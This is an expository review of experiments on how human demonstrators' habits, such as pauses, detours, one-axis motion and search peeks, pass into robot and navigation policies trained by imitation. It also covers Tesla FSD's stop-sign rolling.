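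These patterns matter for research on learning from imperfect demonstrations, which often uses artificial ones, commonly made by adding random noise to a program's clean trajectories. *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (2021) points out that noise added while a robot sits idle for the first two seconds has much less effect than noise added during a maneuver. It also warns that random noise may not reproduce the full range of poor performance. A method that works well on these artificial demonstrations could therefore still do badly on demonstrations from real people.

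Sagheb and Losey treat departures from one underlying policy as noise. This has a different risk, since it might remove a deliberate grip test along with the noise.

### Six operators with smartphones

The ice cream study has one demonstration per person, so it can't show whether individuals have consistent habits. Showing that requires many recordings from each operator. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) provides such a collection, known as robomimic, which operators recorded using the smartphone-based system RoboTurk.

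For most tasks, one experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations. For a second dataset, six operators recorded 50 each. The researchers classed two of the six as "better," two as "okay" and two as "worse." For a task that needs two arms, operators worked in pairs instead, and the six sets of 50 covered every pairing of skill levels.

The average number of steps in a demonstration rises steadily as skill falls:

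| Operators | Lifting a cube | Moving a can | Placing a nut on a rod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single expert | 48 | 116 | 151 |
| Two "better" | 72 | 143 | 185 |
| Two "okay" | 94 | 181 | 265 |
| Two "worse" | 145 | 304 | 357 |

The inexperienced operators were also less consistent. In the can task, the standard deviation of their demonstration lengths was 148 steps, about half their average, while the experienced pair's was 29 steps, about a fifth of theirs.

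Mandlekar and colleagues use a demonstration's length as a proxy for its quality, and policies cloned from the better operators' recordings did generally succeed more often. But a demonstration can be long because the operator moved slowly, missed a grasp, paused or checked something, so by this measure a person who shakes the jar gives a worse demonstration than one who doesn't.

Comparing the expert's dataset with the mixed one doesn't isolate the effect of mixing styles either, because the datasets also differ in size and in the demonstrators' skill.

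### A model that sorted the operators

*Latent Weight Diffusion* (Hegde, Salhotra and colleagues, 2024) reports signs that the six operators differ in more than skill. Its method, later renamed WARPD, compresses a trajectory into 256 numbers and converts them into the weights of a small policy. Training adjusts both steps so that the policy reproduces the recorded actions.

Hegde and colleagues used the model to compress all 300 cube-lifting demonstrations from the six operators, without giving it the operators' identities. They then plotted the compressed trajectories with t-SNE, a technique that places similar items close together on a flat plot. Clusters began to appear, each corresponding to a different operator. They suggest that engineers could use such clusters to filter out unwanted behavior.

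The model never received the operators' names, so clusters that match them are good evidence that each operator's demonstrations have something in common. The similarity is probably in how the operator acted, since the model has to preserve whatever helps it reproduce the operator's actions. But the picture doesn't show which of several possible similarities it is.

The "worse" operators took twice as many steps to lift the cube as the "better" ones, so duration alone could separate those groups, even if their technique were the same. Duration probably isn't the whole explanation. The "better" and "okay" averages are only 22 steps apart, less than the spread within either group, and differences in duration that come from skill wouldn't separate two operators of the same level.

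Network delay is another possible explanation. The operators were tens to several thousand miles from the server that ran the simulation. If the video reached some of them later than others, those operators may have moved more cautiously, so a cluster could reflect an operator's connection as much as the operator's own habits.

The picture also doesn't show how easily the operators can be told apart. A classifier that predicts who made a recording it wasn't trained on would measure this. Random guessing among six operators is right 17% of the time, and a classifier that recognized only the skill level would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy well above 50% would therefore point to differences between individuals beyond skill level.

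The settings also affect how distinct the clusters look. In a block-pushing task, Hegde and colleagues found that a stronger penalty on the compressed numbers drew the trajectories closer together and made them less varied.

Recordings can also contain distinct habits that don't appear as clear clusters in a plot. In another experiment, Hegde and colleagues used recordings of three programs of different skill controlling a simulated running animal. Complete runs of 1,000 steps formed separate groups in a two-dimensional plot, while pieces of 100 steps were harder to tell apart. Yet policies generated from the short pieces still ran like the programs that had produced those pieces, so the model had kept differences that the plot no longer showed clearly.

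Hegde and colleagues also used the running animal to test copying directly. They measured how much of the time its front and back feet touched the ground, and found that policies generated from complete runs reproduced each program's pattern. This is more direct evidence of copying than the cube-lifting clusters, but the demonstrators were programs, and one of them acted at random.

### Rolling through stop signs

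Human drivers often slow down at stop signs without stopping completely, a habit the task doesn't require. Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), is the clearest case of a developer linking this habit to training data.

*Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) describes a live-streamed drive with version 12 before its public release. Musk said that no line of code told the car to stop at a stop sign, and that the system learned from videos of people driving Teslas. At one intersection the car slowed for a stop sign but drove over the painted stop marker without halting. Ashok Elluswamy, the head of the software team, cited data Tesla had analyzed and said that only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs. Musk said Tesla had specially trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted.

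If Elluswamy's figure is right, a policy that copied drivers perfectly would stop at about one sign in 200. To make full stops count for half of the training signal, engineers would have to give each one 199 times the weight of a rolling stop. Musk's remark suggests Tesla expected ordinary copying to produce too few stops, and the drive suggests Tesla's correction hadn't fully worked. In Kothari's account, neither man said outright that human data caused this roll.

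The drive took place before the learned system reached customers. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla moved city driving to a fully learned network during 2024 and completed the switch at the end of September. Tesla's *Article 39* page on the deployed system confirms that the network learns to imitate human driving that is "high quality and safe." These sources show that the released software imitates people, but not that imitation is why it rolls through stop signs.

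Teslarati, citing the writer Walter Isaacson, reported that a US safety body was studying whether self-driving cars should be allowed to imitate habits such as creeping at stop signs.

An earlier version of FSD also rolled through stop signs, but in that case Tesla had programmed it to. Tesla introduced the function in October 2020, according to the AI Incident Database. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037*, from the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, states that the car could pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour only if it met several conditions. These included that it detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, that visibility was sufficient, and that every road at the intersection had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. Tesla recalled the software in January 2022. The recall affected up to 53,822 vehicles by NHTSA's count, and Tesla's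 *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* announced an update to turn the function off.

The programmed roll and a copied one could look the same to someone standing at the intersection. Telling them apart requires knowing how the developers built the software.

Even an error that a developer blames on training data may come from a lack of examples rather than a habit copied from the demonstrators. During the 2023 drive, the car also started to go straight through a red light when the left-turn signal turned green. Musk's solution, as Vice quotes him, was to give the network more video of traffic lights. On his account, the data contained too few examples of the situation.

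### From a pattern to its cause

Everyone in the ice cream study used the same type of controller, and all six robomimic operators used smartphones, so neither set of recordings can show how people would have moved with a different interface. Fang and colleagues plausibly argue that the controller encouraged participants to move along one axis at a time. But lowering the gripper to a jar and lifting the jar off a shelf are mostly vertical movements with any device, so the task must account for some of the 75%.

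A habit's frequency in the recordings also doesn't determine whether a policy will copy it. In the experiments on idle openings, copying depended on the type of model.

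## Experiments on teleoperated robots

Recording the same tasks with two devices can help separate the device's influence from the task's. *U-ARM* (2025) compares a joystick controller with a leader arm, which the operator moves by hand while the robot copies it. Joystick paths typically consisted of straight segments along one axis at a time, while leader-arm paths were closer to natural human movement. This supports Fang and colleagues' view that the game controller encouraged the one-axis pattern in the ice cream demonstrations.

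Equipment shapes the operator's motion, and training then copies some of that motion into the policy. Most experiments test only one of these steps.

### How the control system changes the operator's motion

In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer team tested three ways of controlling a robot that has a mobile base, a waist, a head and two arms:

- Hand controllers drive every part of the body, and the operator switches modes to change parts.
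- Software works out the waist's motion from where the operator wants the hands to go, and the controllers drive the rest.
- A headset also takes over the base and the head.

The team ran each configuration 30 times on two tasks. The median time to pick an item off the floor and put it on a table behind the robot was 35.7 seconds with the first configuration, 26.7 with the second and 16.7 with the third, which used a headset. The times to wipe two spots on a table were 27.0, 19.3 and 15.3 seconds. Compared with the first configuration, the headset configuration reduced the time by 53% on the pick-and-place task and 43% on the wiping task.

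Some of that saving comes from overlapping movements. An operator who turns the base while reaching finishes sooner than one who turns and then reaches, even if neither movement changes. But a policy trained on the second operator's recordings can copy both the sequence and any pause for switching modes.

Practice has a similar effect. In the team's logs, novices tend to move one body part at a time, while experienced operators overlap their movements more often. Over five to seven weeks, six operators went from about 180–400 successful items per hour to 790–1,030. A policy trained on data from the operators' first weeks could therefore learn a different style from one trained on data they recorded two months later on the same equipment.

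The team also measured how much delay slowed operators in a simulation, where they moved a gripper to random positions and orientations as fast as they could. With a 2-centimeter target, an extra 200 milliseconds of delay doubled the mean time from about 13 seconds to 26, and an extra 800 milliseconds raised it to about 62. Each condition had only ten trials. The team attributes the extra time to overshooting, waiting and steering back. Once the delay was below about 100 milliseconds, reducing it further helped little.

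Engineers can easily overlook such delays. The team found filters that took less than 0.01 milliseconds to compute but made the robot's motion lag behind the command by more than 200 milliseconds at some motion frequencies.

In *ExtremControl*, operators of a humanoid robot returned 80% of ping-pong balls when the total delay was about 50 milliseconds, but only 20% when it was about 200. Ping-pong leaves no time to wait for the video, so delay causes misses. In a slow grasping task, the operator can still succeed by waiting and correcting. Policies probably inherit more habits from slow tasks, because the waiting and correcting end up in demonstrations that count as successes.

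A stiff robot can also force the operator to make corrections. In the Maniformer experiments, an experienced operator performed four tasks under position control, which holds the arm to its commanded path, and under force control, which lets it give way on contact. The operator always succeeded under force control. Under position control, the success rate was 100% for stacking blocks but 80–87% for opening a door, wiping a whiteboard and carrying a box with both hands. The peak force on the door was 120.5 newtons under position control and 34.6 under force control. The same stiff controller might therefore leave many corrections in recordings of door opening and almost none in recordings of block stacking.

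### The detour experiment

In one experiment, the Maniformer team traced how detours in the demonstrations carry over into the policy. The robot picks up a block and places it with its right arm, then does the same with its left. The team trained four policies on 100 demonstrations each, of which 0%, 20%, 50% or 80% contained pauses and detours. On average, the demonstrations with pauses and detours had wrist paths 33% longer than the clean ones and about 1.8 times the *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes. All four policies started from π0.5, a model already trained on data from many robots.

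The team then ran the policies on a real robot and took the same measurements from the rollouts as from the demonstrations. Between 0% and 80% detour trajectories, the average wrist path grew by 0.215 meters in the demonstrations and by 0.194 meters in the policy's runs, which gives a retention ratio of

$$R = \frac{0.194}{0.215} \approx 0.90$$

The policy therefore kept about 90% of the added distance. It kept only about 45% of the added jerk:

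| Measure | Demonstrations, 0% → 80% | Policy, 0% → 80% | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist path (m) | 0.83 → 1.04 | 0.94 → 1.13 | 0.90 |
| Joint jerk (rad/s³) | 3.29 → 5.46 | 3.23 → 4.21 | 0.45 |
| Joint acceleration (rad/s²) | 0.26 → 0.48 | 0.25 → 0.32 | 0.3 |
| Brief slowdowns per 10 runs | 23.0 → 28.3 | 24.0 → 32.0 | 1.5 |

Estimating the effect of the detours requires a comparison with a policy trained on clean demonstrations, because even that policy's wrist path, at 0.94 meters, was 11 centimeters longer than in its own demonstrations. The 80% policy's path was 30 centimeters longer than in the clean demonstrations, but the detours account for only about 19 of those centimeters.

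With the extra motion, the time from the first movement to the final release grew 29%, from 25.3 seconds to 32.6. Nearly half of that increase was already present at 20%, where the time was 28.6 seconds. The wrist's average speed while moving hardly changed, so the team attributes the extra time mainly to longer paths and more waiting. Direction reversals rose from 3.2 to 10.0, and peaks in speed rose from 10.8 to 19.1 per meter of path.

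The results for pauses show no steady trend, with 24.0, 23.3, 37.0 and 32.0 brief slowdowns per ten runs across the four policies. Between 0% and 50%, the retention ratio would be above 5, because the demonstrations gained only 2.3 slowdowns per ten. The detour trajectories averaged 1.6 single-arm pauses longer than 0.3 seconds, compared with 1.1 in the clean ones. Because the demonstrations differed so little, the experiment is a weak test of whether π0.5 copies pauses.

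Some of the rough motion may be a habit that none of the policy's demonstrators had. π0.5 predicts its actions in short sequences, called *action chunks*, and the team measured how much the speed at the start of a new chunk differed from the speed in the old one. The mismatch rose from 0.36 with clean demonstrations to 0.58 at 20%, although the average jerk had barely changed, and reached 0.78 at 80%. The team conjectures, but has not tested, that pauses and disturbances make the actions recorded for a given state less certain, so successive chunks match less closely.

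The 90% figure is uncertain partly because training runs can differ a lot by chance. The team acknowledges that some of its experiments used a single training run, and it gives the averages without a spread. If the policy's added path were off by two centimeters either way, the ratio could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.0. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, one Diffusion Policy run failed all 20 attempts, which accounts for most of a drop in that method's average. However, in the detour experiment, the policies' path length, jerk and completion time all rose with every increase in the share of detours, which would be surprising if chance were the main cause.

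The detours were also probably deliberate, since the team mixed them in at fixed proportions. This makes the size of the change clear, but deliberate detours may differ from natural ones. If operators all swing out to the same side when they make a detour on purpose, the policy gets many examples of one alternative route. Natural detours may be more scattered and therefore harder to copy, although an awkward joint limit can push every operator into the same detour at the same spot. The 90% figure may therefore be too high or too low for ordinary data, and it comes from one task and one policy model.

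### Where averaging smooths a habit away

The difference between path and jerk probably comes from which examples the policy averages. Sudden accelerations occur at slightly different points in different demonstrations, so most of the examples for any one observation are smooth. But a detour takes the arm to places it never reaches in the clean demonstrations. The only nearby examples there come from other detours, and averaging them produces another detour.

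The average path length doesn't show how often the policy makes a detour. The policy could make a full-sized detour in 80% of its runs, as the mixture formula predicts, or a detour about 80% as large in every run. The individual path lengths would form two clusters in the first case and one in the second. Further training could help remove the habit in the first case by favoring the clean runs the policy already makes, but in the second case there are no clean runs to favor.

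During a pause, unlike a detour, the arm stays where it is and the images barely change. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* provides a natural example. A single operator recorded all the demonstrations and waited a median of 2.8 seconds before moving. With the better of two finetuning methods, π0.5 policies trained on the untrimmed recordings took a median of 1.3 seconds to turn a joint by 20 degrees. Diffusion Policy trained on the trimmed recordings took 1.1 seconds. π0.5 therefore reproduced little of the long pause, although it had kept most of a detour in another laboratory's experiment.

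SmolVLA, a compact pretrained model, did not start in 94 of 200 runs on the same recordings. In the other 106 runs, it took a median of 3.6 seconds to start.

Idle openings in the demonstrations made freezing much more likely but not certain, and lighting also affected it. Five Diffusion Policy models trained on untrimmed demonstrations started moving in 2 of 50 runs in dim light and 16 of 50 in bright light, which was closer to the light in the demonstrations. Two other models trained on untrimmed demonstrations, from a later round of training, started moving in most of their runs.

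The loss function can also affect how a policy reproduces pauses in the demonstrations. Squared error makes the policy slow down, as in the example of the six operators, but absolute error can make it stop completely. If the robot holds still in 60% of the examples for an observation and moves in the other 40%, absolute error is lowest at the median speed, which is zero.

The main policy in *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* was trained with a loss equivalent to absolute error. On simulated two-arm tasks, 84.9% of its failed runs contained idling. Its sampled actions varied about a sixth as much in idle states as elsewhere, so it was repeating nearly the same small action rather than switching between moving and waiting. This could be because absolute error favors the median action, although the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

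To remove pauses from the data, the researchers filtered out small actions. They also let the policy carry out longer sequences before replanning. These changes cut idling to 3.5% of failures but often lowered overall success, possibly because operators also use small actions for precise work.

*MoMaGen* (2025) describes a similar filter for demonstrations recorded in simulation, where operators hesitated before grasping because they had trouble judging depth. The filter removes any five-step interval in which the joints barely move, so it would also remove a deliberate wait.

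A policy can idle even if its demonstrators didn't hesitate. On a connector-insertion task with a real robot hand, the base policy idled in 90% of its failures, even though its training data contained no pauses. The data came from a reinforcement learning agent in simulation, and the researchers attribute the idling to differences between the simulator and the real world.

### From the interface to the policy

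Li and colleagues changed the interface and then trained policies on the results. Their single demonstrator recorded 100 trajectories with each interface for each of three tasks: opening a drawer, turning over a glass, and pressing the pump on a bottle of hand sanitizer. The researchers then trained a Diffusion Policy on each set. To measure how consistent the actions were, they computed

$$\text{ActionVariance}(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\left(a - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{(\hat s,\hat a)\in NN(s,D,K)}\hat a\right)^2$$

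For each recorded action $a$, the formula takes the $K$ recorded states closest to $s$, averages their actions, and measures how far $a$ is from that average. The same calculation on states instead of actions gives a measure of state diversity.

On the drawer and glass tasks, kinesthetic teaching produced smoother and more consistent actions than the VR controller or the SpaceMouse, while the two teleoperation methods covered a wider range of states. Policies trained on the kinesthetic data succeeded most often on both tasks, by a large margin on the drawer.

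On the sanitizer task, kinesthetic teaching did worse. The recordings didn't capture how hard the person had pressed, so the first replay failed. The researchers then replayed the motion, correcting each command based on the error in the first attempt. This worked the pump but made the recorded actions very jerky. The correction formula, not the demonstrator, introduced the jerks, so a distinctive style in the demonstrations can come from the recording software alone.

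The success rates are rough because each policy had only 20 attempts, half of them in situations unlike the training data. On the glass task, the policy trained on kinesthetic demonstrations succeeded in 70% of its attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. A policy trained on a mixture of kinesthetic and VR demonstrations reached 75%, which is one more success. Across the drawer and glass tasks, mixing did better than the single-interface baselines by 20% on average.

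One person recorded both of Li and colleagues' datasets, so the mixture combined data from two interfaces but not two people's strategies. It also covered a wider range of states than data from either interface alone. This may explain why Li and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Guo and colleagues' finding that mixing operators lowers success.

Li and colleagues also had 12 students use all three interfaces. The students needed less practice with kinesthetic teaching but found it the most physically demanding. Most preferred teleoperation for collecting data on a large scale. The researchers left the six participants with little or no experience out of the analysis of consistency because their demonstrations were too noisy and varied, but people like them could supply much of the data in a crowdsourced collection.

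What operators see can matter too. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026) had 18 novices use hand tracking to control a simulated robot hand and put a mug in a box. Six saw the hand's real shape, six saw only colored points at its joints and fingertips, and six saw the same points with only the thumb and index finger colored. The last group succeeded in 441 of 600 trials, against 320 for the first and 352 for the second. The jerk of their movements also varied less from trial to trial. But the hand's path averaged 2.00 to 2.03 meters in all three groups, compared with 1.55 meters for four experts who saw the real shape. Inexperience therefore seems to explain the novices' longer paths better than the display does.

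The researchers trained policies on 100 successful demonstrations from each group. When the policies took a three-dimensional scan of the scene and the robot's joint readings as input, the thumb-and-index group's data gave the lowest success rate of the three novice groups, 46.3% within 400 steps. When they took the positions of the points as input, the same group's data gave the highest rate, 57.3%, one percentage point above the next novice group. With either input, policies trained on the experts' demonstrations did better than those trained on any novice group's. More consistent demonstrations did not always produce a better policy. But each group had only six people, so a few individuals could account for much of the difference, and the two kinds of policy differed in architecture as well as input.

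Both of these studies measure policies by success, so they can't give retention ratios. *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks $(ST)^2$* (2025) does measure how policies move. It compares policies that users taught in one long demonstration with policies that users taught in segments of their own choosing. The segmented policies had a mean jerk score of 8.9 (standard deviation 3.1), against 10.5 (standard deviation 10.0) for the others, and took about the same time. The means are close compared with the spread, so teaching in segments may mainly have prevented a few very jerky policies.

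### Policies from skilled and unskilled operators

Mandlekar and colleagues trained policies on the recordings from their "better," "okay" and "worse" pairs of operators. The success rates, in percent, depend on both the operators' skill and whether the policy has memory:

| Training data | Can, no memory | Can, memory | Nut, no memory | Nut, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Better" pair | 83.3 | 99.3 | 58.7 | 66.0 |
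| "Okay" pair | 72.0 | 95.3 | 27.3 | 45.3 |
| "Worse" pair | 56.7 | 92.0 | 22.0 | 39.3 |
| "Better" and "worse" pairs | 76.0 | 100.0 | 46.7 | 73.3 |

Each pair supplied 100 demonstrations, so the combined set has 200. Adding the "worse" pair's demonstrations to the "better" pair's made the policy without memory less successful on both tasks, but it made the policy with memory slightly to moderately more successful.

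One possible reason is that memory helps a policy keep to one operator's style. But memory would also help if a single operator gave all the demonstrations, since people's next actions depend on what they have just been doing. The success rates are consistent with both explanations.

Success rates also hide slow habits. The policies had 500 steps to finish, well more than even the "worse" operators took on average, so a policy could reproduce all of an operator's hesitation and still count as successful.

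A smaller test by Mandlekar and colleagues measures more directly how policies copy demonstrations. One operator recorded two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions, one putting the can in the bin and the other tossing it out of the robot's workspace. A policy that copied this mixture perfectly would succeed half the time. Policies without memory succeeded 64% of the time and those with memory 70%, which at first suggests that they copied the good demonstrations more than the bad ones.

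But each score is the best of 40 evaluations during training, each with only 50 runs. If a policy's true success rate stayed at 50%, its best score would still average about 65%. The scores are therefore close to what plain copying would produce.

### Letting the robot make the awkward motion

Van Haastregt and colleagues suspect that policies copy the motions that an interface makes awkward. For these motions, such as unscrewing a cap, they let the operator trigger a programmed routine. The recording includes the trigger, so the policy can learn to start the routine itself.

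To test this in simulation, they took existing human demonstrations of two tasks, placing a nut on a peg and putting a mug in a drawer. They replayed each demonstration with a routine in place of part of the human's motion, and kept the ones that still succeeded. They trained one policy on the original demonstrations, one on the edited motion without the trigger, and one on the edited motion with it. Each had 1,500 test runs per task:

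| Training data | Nut, success | Mug, success |
|---|---|---|
| Original human motion | 37.2% | 20.3% |
| Edited motion, no trigger | 29.7% | 24.3% |
| Edited motion with trigger | 53.1% | 32.3% |

Without the trigger, replacing the awkward human motion with the routine helped a little with the mug but made the nut policy worse, which suggests that awkward motion wasn't the main obstacle. The nut policy received only the image from a camera on the robot's wrist, while the routine also used the gripper's exact position. The edit therefore removed some of the human's style but added movements that depended on information the policy didn't have.

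On a real robot, the researchers recorded every demonstration with the routines and compared policies with and without the trigger, in 21 attempts per task. The policy succeeded 13 times with the trigger and 12 without it at drawing liquid from a vial, 15 and 13 times at moving liquid between containers, and 14 and 8 times at unscrewing a cap. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the failures with the cap have a clear pattern. Without the trigger, the policy turned the cap once or twice and then tried to lift it while it was still threaded. A closed cap looks almost the same as one turned once, so the image doesn't show how many turns remain.

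## Experiments comparing crowdworkers with scripted planners

Scripted planners can produce millions of demonstrations without the errors people make when using a joystick. But these demonstrations have their own patterns. A planner with a map takes a direct route to its target, while one that searches at random may push an object away from its goal before bringing it back. Researchers have tested how well policies learn from such demonstrations to search houses and handle objects.

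### Finding an object in an unfamiliar house

In the object-search task that Ramrakhya and colleagues gave to crowdworkers, a robot starts at a random place in a house and has to find, for example, a chair. It succeeds if it stops within a meter of one, at a point from which it could turn to see it, in at most 500 steps. This doesn't distinguish a robot that walks straight to the chair from one that tours the house first, so researchers also report *success weighted by path length* (SPL):

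$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i, \ell_i)}$$

Success weighted by path length (SPL) is an average over all runs. A failed run scores 0, and a successful run scores the length of the shortest path to the target divided by the length of the path the robot took. A robot that travels 20 meters to a chair 10 meters away scores 50%. A robot that has to search can score close to 100% only by luck. In houses outside the training set, people found the object in 93.7% of runs, but their SPL was only 42.5%, so their successful runs scored about 45% on average.

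The workers' demonstrations averaged 243 steps, while the shortest paths computed by a planner averaged 67. To make the total number of steps similar, the researchers compared 35,000 human demonstrations (8.4 million steps) with 114,000 shortest paths (7.6 million steps). The policy cloned from people succeeded in 31.6% of runs, with an SPL (success weighted by path length) of 8.5%, compared with 4.4% and 2.2% for the policy cloned from shortest paths. The results were similar on a task that required finding an object and carrying it to a given place. With objects in new positions in familiar houses, the policy cloned from people succeeded in 17.6% of runs and the one cloned from shortest paths in 1.9%.

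Most of the workers' extra steps came from searching rather than clumsiness. On average, the workers saw 68% of the navigable area, about twice as much as a robot sees on the shortest path. A policy trained only on shortest paths has no examples of searching to copy, which is a simple case of the imitation gap.

People search partly by guessing which room an object is likely to be in. To remove that advantage, the researchers had workers look for objects placed in arbitrary locations. Replacing 10,000 of 50,000 ordinary demonstrations with these searches left the policy's success rate almost unchanged, at 33.2% compared with 32.4%. Demonstrations of thorough searching therefore seem about as useful for training as demonstrations of informed guessing.

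### Peeks and panoramic turns

To find out which search habits the policies had picked up, Ramrakhya and colleagues sampled 300 runs for each kind of agent. They write that they categorized the behavior by hand, but their appendix defines it by rules that a program could apply using the boundaries of each room:

- Peek: the robot returns to the previous room after only about ten steps in another.
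- Panoramic turn: the robot stands in one place and turns left and right.
- Exhaustive search: the robot sees at least 75% of the navigable area.

The figures below are percentages. The reinforcement learning (RL) agent learned from rewards for exploring and for approaching the target, without demonstrations.

| Agent | Peeks | Panoramic turns | Exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned from people | 19.6 ± 4.4 | 4.3 ± 2.3 | 55.3 ± 5.6 |
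| Cloned from shortest paths | 3.0 ± 1.9 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 10.1 ± 3.5 |
| RL agent | 9.7 ± 5.5 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 49.0 ± 7.0 |
| People | 13.8 ± 3.9 | 5.1 ± 2.4 | 52.1 ± 5.6 |

Most of these error bars match a 95% confidence interval for a share of 300 runs, though the RL agent's are wider. The difference in peeking between the two cloned policies is far too large to be due to chance, and the difference between the human-trained policy and the RL agent is probably real too. The figures aren't enough to show that the human-trained policy peeks more than people do. The zeros are also uncertain, because an agent that makes a panoramic turn in 1% of its runs has about a 5% chance of making none in 300.

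Panoramic turns are the best candidate for a style signature. The RL agent made none in its sampled runs yet succeeded almost as often as the best human-trained policy (34.6% against 35.4%), so the task doesn't seem to require them. The retention ratio is 4.3/5.1, or about 0.84, if people's runs here resemble their demonstrations and shortest paths contain no such turns. But this estimate is based on roughly 13 runs by the policy and 15 by people, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.8. Peeking looks more like a strategy, since the RL agent also learned to do it, though about half as often.

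The share of the house that the robot sees gives another estimate. This share was 34.5 percentage points higher in the human demonstrations than in the shortest paths, and 40.9 points higher in the policy cloned from people than in the one cloned from shortest paths, a ratio of about 1.2. The larger gap between the policies may reflect longer runs rather than an exaggerated habit. The policy cloned from people failed in about two thirds of its runs, and a robot that hasn't found its target may keep looking until the step limit, whereas a person stops on finding it. Longer runs also leave more time for peeks.

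The human-trained policies also stood idle and looked around, which the other agents didn't do. Ramrakhya and colleagues mention this in passing and give no count. The search task has no command for doing nothing, so the idling must consist of turning or tilting the camera on the spot. Their carrying task has one, and workers used it often. The researchers suggest the workers were planning their next moves. A policy that copies the pause probably gains nothing from it, because it doesn't use the time to plan.

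### Shortest paths that led to exploration

In *SPOC*, Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues (2023) trained a policy to imitate a planner that knows where every object is. The planner picks the nearest target, follows the shortest path to it, turns to face it and stops. The policy sees only images from two color cameras and a signal for whether the robot is holding something. In new simulated houses, a policy trained on these demonstrations alone found its target in 57.0% of 200 runs. The researchers show examples of the policy searching by looking into rooms and backtracking, although no demonstration contained either behavior. They don't count these behaviors, so the results can't be compared directly with the peeking rates from the crowdworker study.

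A program generated about 200,000 houses for the project, though the object-search demonstrations came from only about 10,000 of them. The researchers then changed one part of the method at a time. They trained the policies in the first three rows of this table on object search only, and the others on four tasks at once:

| Version | Success (%) | Rooms visited (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Object search only | 57.0 | 51.5 |
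| 100 houses, same number of demonstrations | 43.5 | 53.6 |
| Planner that explores before it sees the target | 46.5 | 47.7 |
| Four tasks | 55.0 | 56.3 |
| Older image encoder (CLIP ResNet-50) | 19.6 | 44.1 |
| Training clips of 10 steps, not 100 | 34.0 | 46.3 |
| Recurrent network in place of a transformer | 44.7 | 47.7 |
| True object detection | 85.0 | 58.7 |

In the last version, the simulator gives the policy the target's location in the image whenever the target is in view. Success rose from 55% to 85%, and from 33.7% to 83.9% on a harder benchmark with 863 types of object. Ehsani and colleagues conclude that the policy usually fails because it doesn't recognize the object, not because it doesn't explore.

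The column for rooms visited supports them. Success varies from about 20% to 85%, while the share of rooms visited stays between 44% and 59%. By comparison, the robot visits about 30% of the rooms when it starts in front of an object it has to pick up. But the share of rooms visited is a crude measure of exploration, since a robot that finds its target early visits fewer rooms, and even a direct route can cross several.

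The policy that reached 85% was also trained on more than shortest paths to objects. One of the four tasks was to visit every room, which the planner demonstrated by walking to the center of each. These tours supplied about 20 million of the 40 million training frames. The policy trained only on object search had no tours in its training data, so its 57% is better evidence that cloning shortest paths can produce a policy that can search.

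A policy cloned from shortest paths could learn to explore without seeing an example of exploration. When the target is out of view, the planner still heads toward it, often through a doorway, and the clone learns the average of these choices. It would then tend to leave rooms that don't contain the target and to favor rooms that often do. Many demonstrations probably begin in a dead end, because the robot starts at a random place, so the clone could learn to back out of one even though a shortest path never does so midway. The researchers also randomly shifted the time labels on training clips, which makes the middle of a run harder to distinguish from the beginning. This account fits the results, but the experiments don't test it. It would also explain why averaging does less harm here, where entering the wrong room only wastes time, than in the four-door example, where a wrong guess reduced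 the reward.

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Ehsani and colleagues suspect that earlier studies, including *PIRLNav*, used too few houses. Ramrakhya and colleagues had 56 training houses for object search. But cutting SPOC's houses from 10,000 to 100 only reduced its success from 57.0% to 43.5%, still about ten times the 4.4% in the earlier study. The number of houses matters but can't explain the whole difference.

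The image encoder had a larger effect, since a robot that searches well can still walk past a chair it doesn't recognize. SPOC uses a recent encoder trained to match images with text. The earlier policy learned to process color images from scratch, and also used a pretrained depth encoder and a program that labels objects. Replacing SPOC's encoder with an older one lowered performance by 35 percentage points.

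Memory could also matter, since a robot that forgets which rooms it has checked may search them again. SPOC scored 21 points lower when trained on shorter clips and 10 points lower with a recurrent network, the type of network the earlier policy used.

With any one of these changes alone, SPOC still succeeded at least four times as often as the earlier shortest-path clone. Several weaknesses together could do more damage than their separate effects suggest, but neither study tested this. Ehsani and colleagues also didn't train their model on human demonstrations, which might have worked better still. The exploring planner is a poor substitute for a person because it uses the simulator's knowledge of where objects are to head for those it hasn't yet seen, until it has seen 75% of the objects in the room. A policy that copies it lacks that knowledge, which creates a new imitation gap.

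The tasks may also have differed in difficulty. SPOC's houses have 4.5 rooms on average, and its object-search demonstrations last about 50 steps of at most 20 centimeters. The earlier shortest paths last 67 steps of at most 25 centimeters. A robot is more likely to come across the target without searching when the route is shorter. But RL agents succeeded at similar rates on the two tasks, 36.5% in SPOC's houses and 34.6% in the others. This is weak evidence against a large difference in difficulty, because the agents were different.

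The more recent *IntentNav* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a policy's habits depend on what it is trained to predict. It trained a vision-language model on 23,767 of the crowdworkers' demonstrations. The model chooses the next place to go from a list of candidates, which are edges of the explored area and likely sightings of the target, instead of copying individual key presses. To label the demonstrations, a program looks ahead until the worker has moved forward at least six times and then works out which edge the worker was heading for. The labels therefore leave out small turns on the spot, and a separate program does the walking, so the policy can learn where people look without learning how they move.

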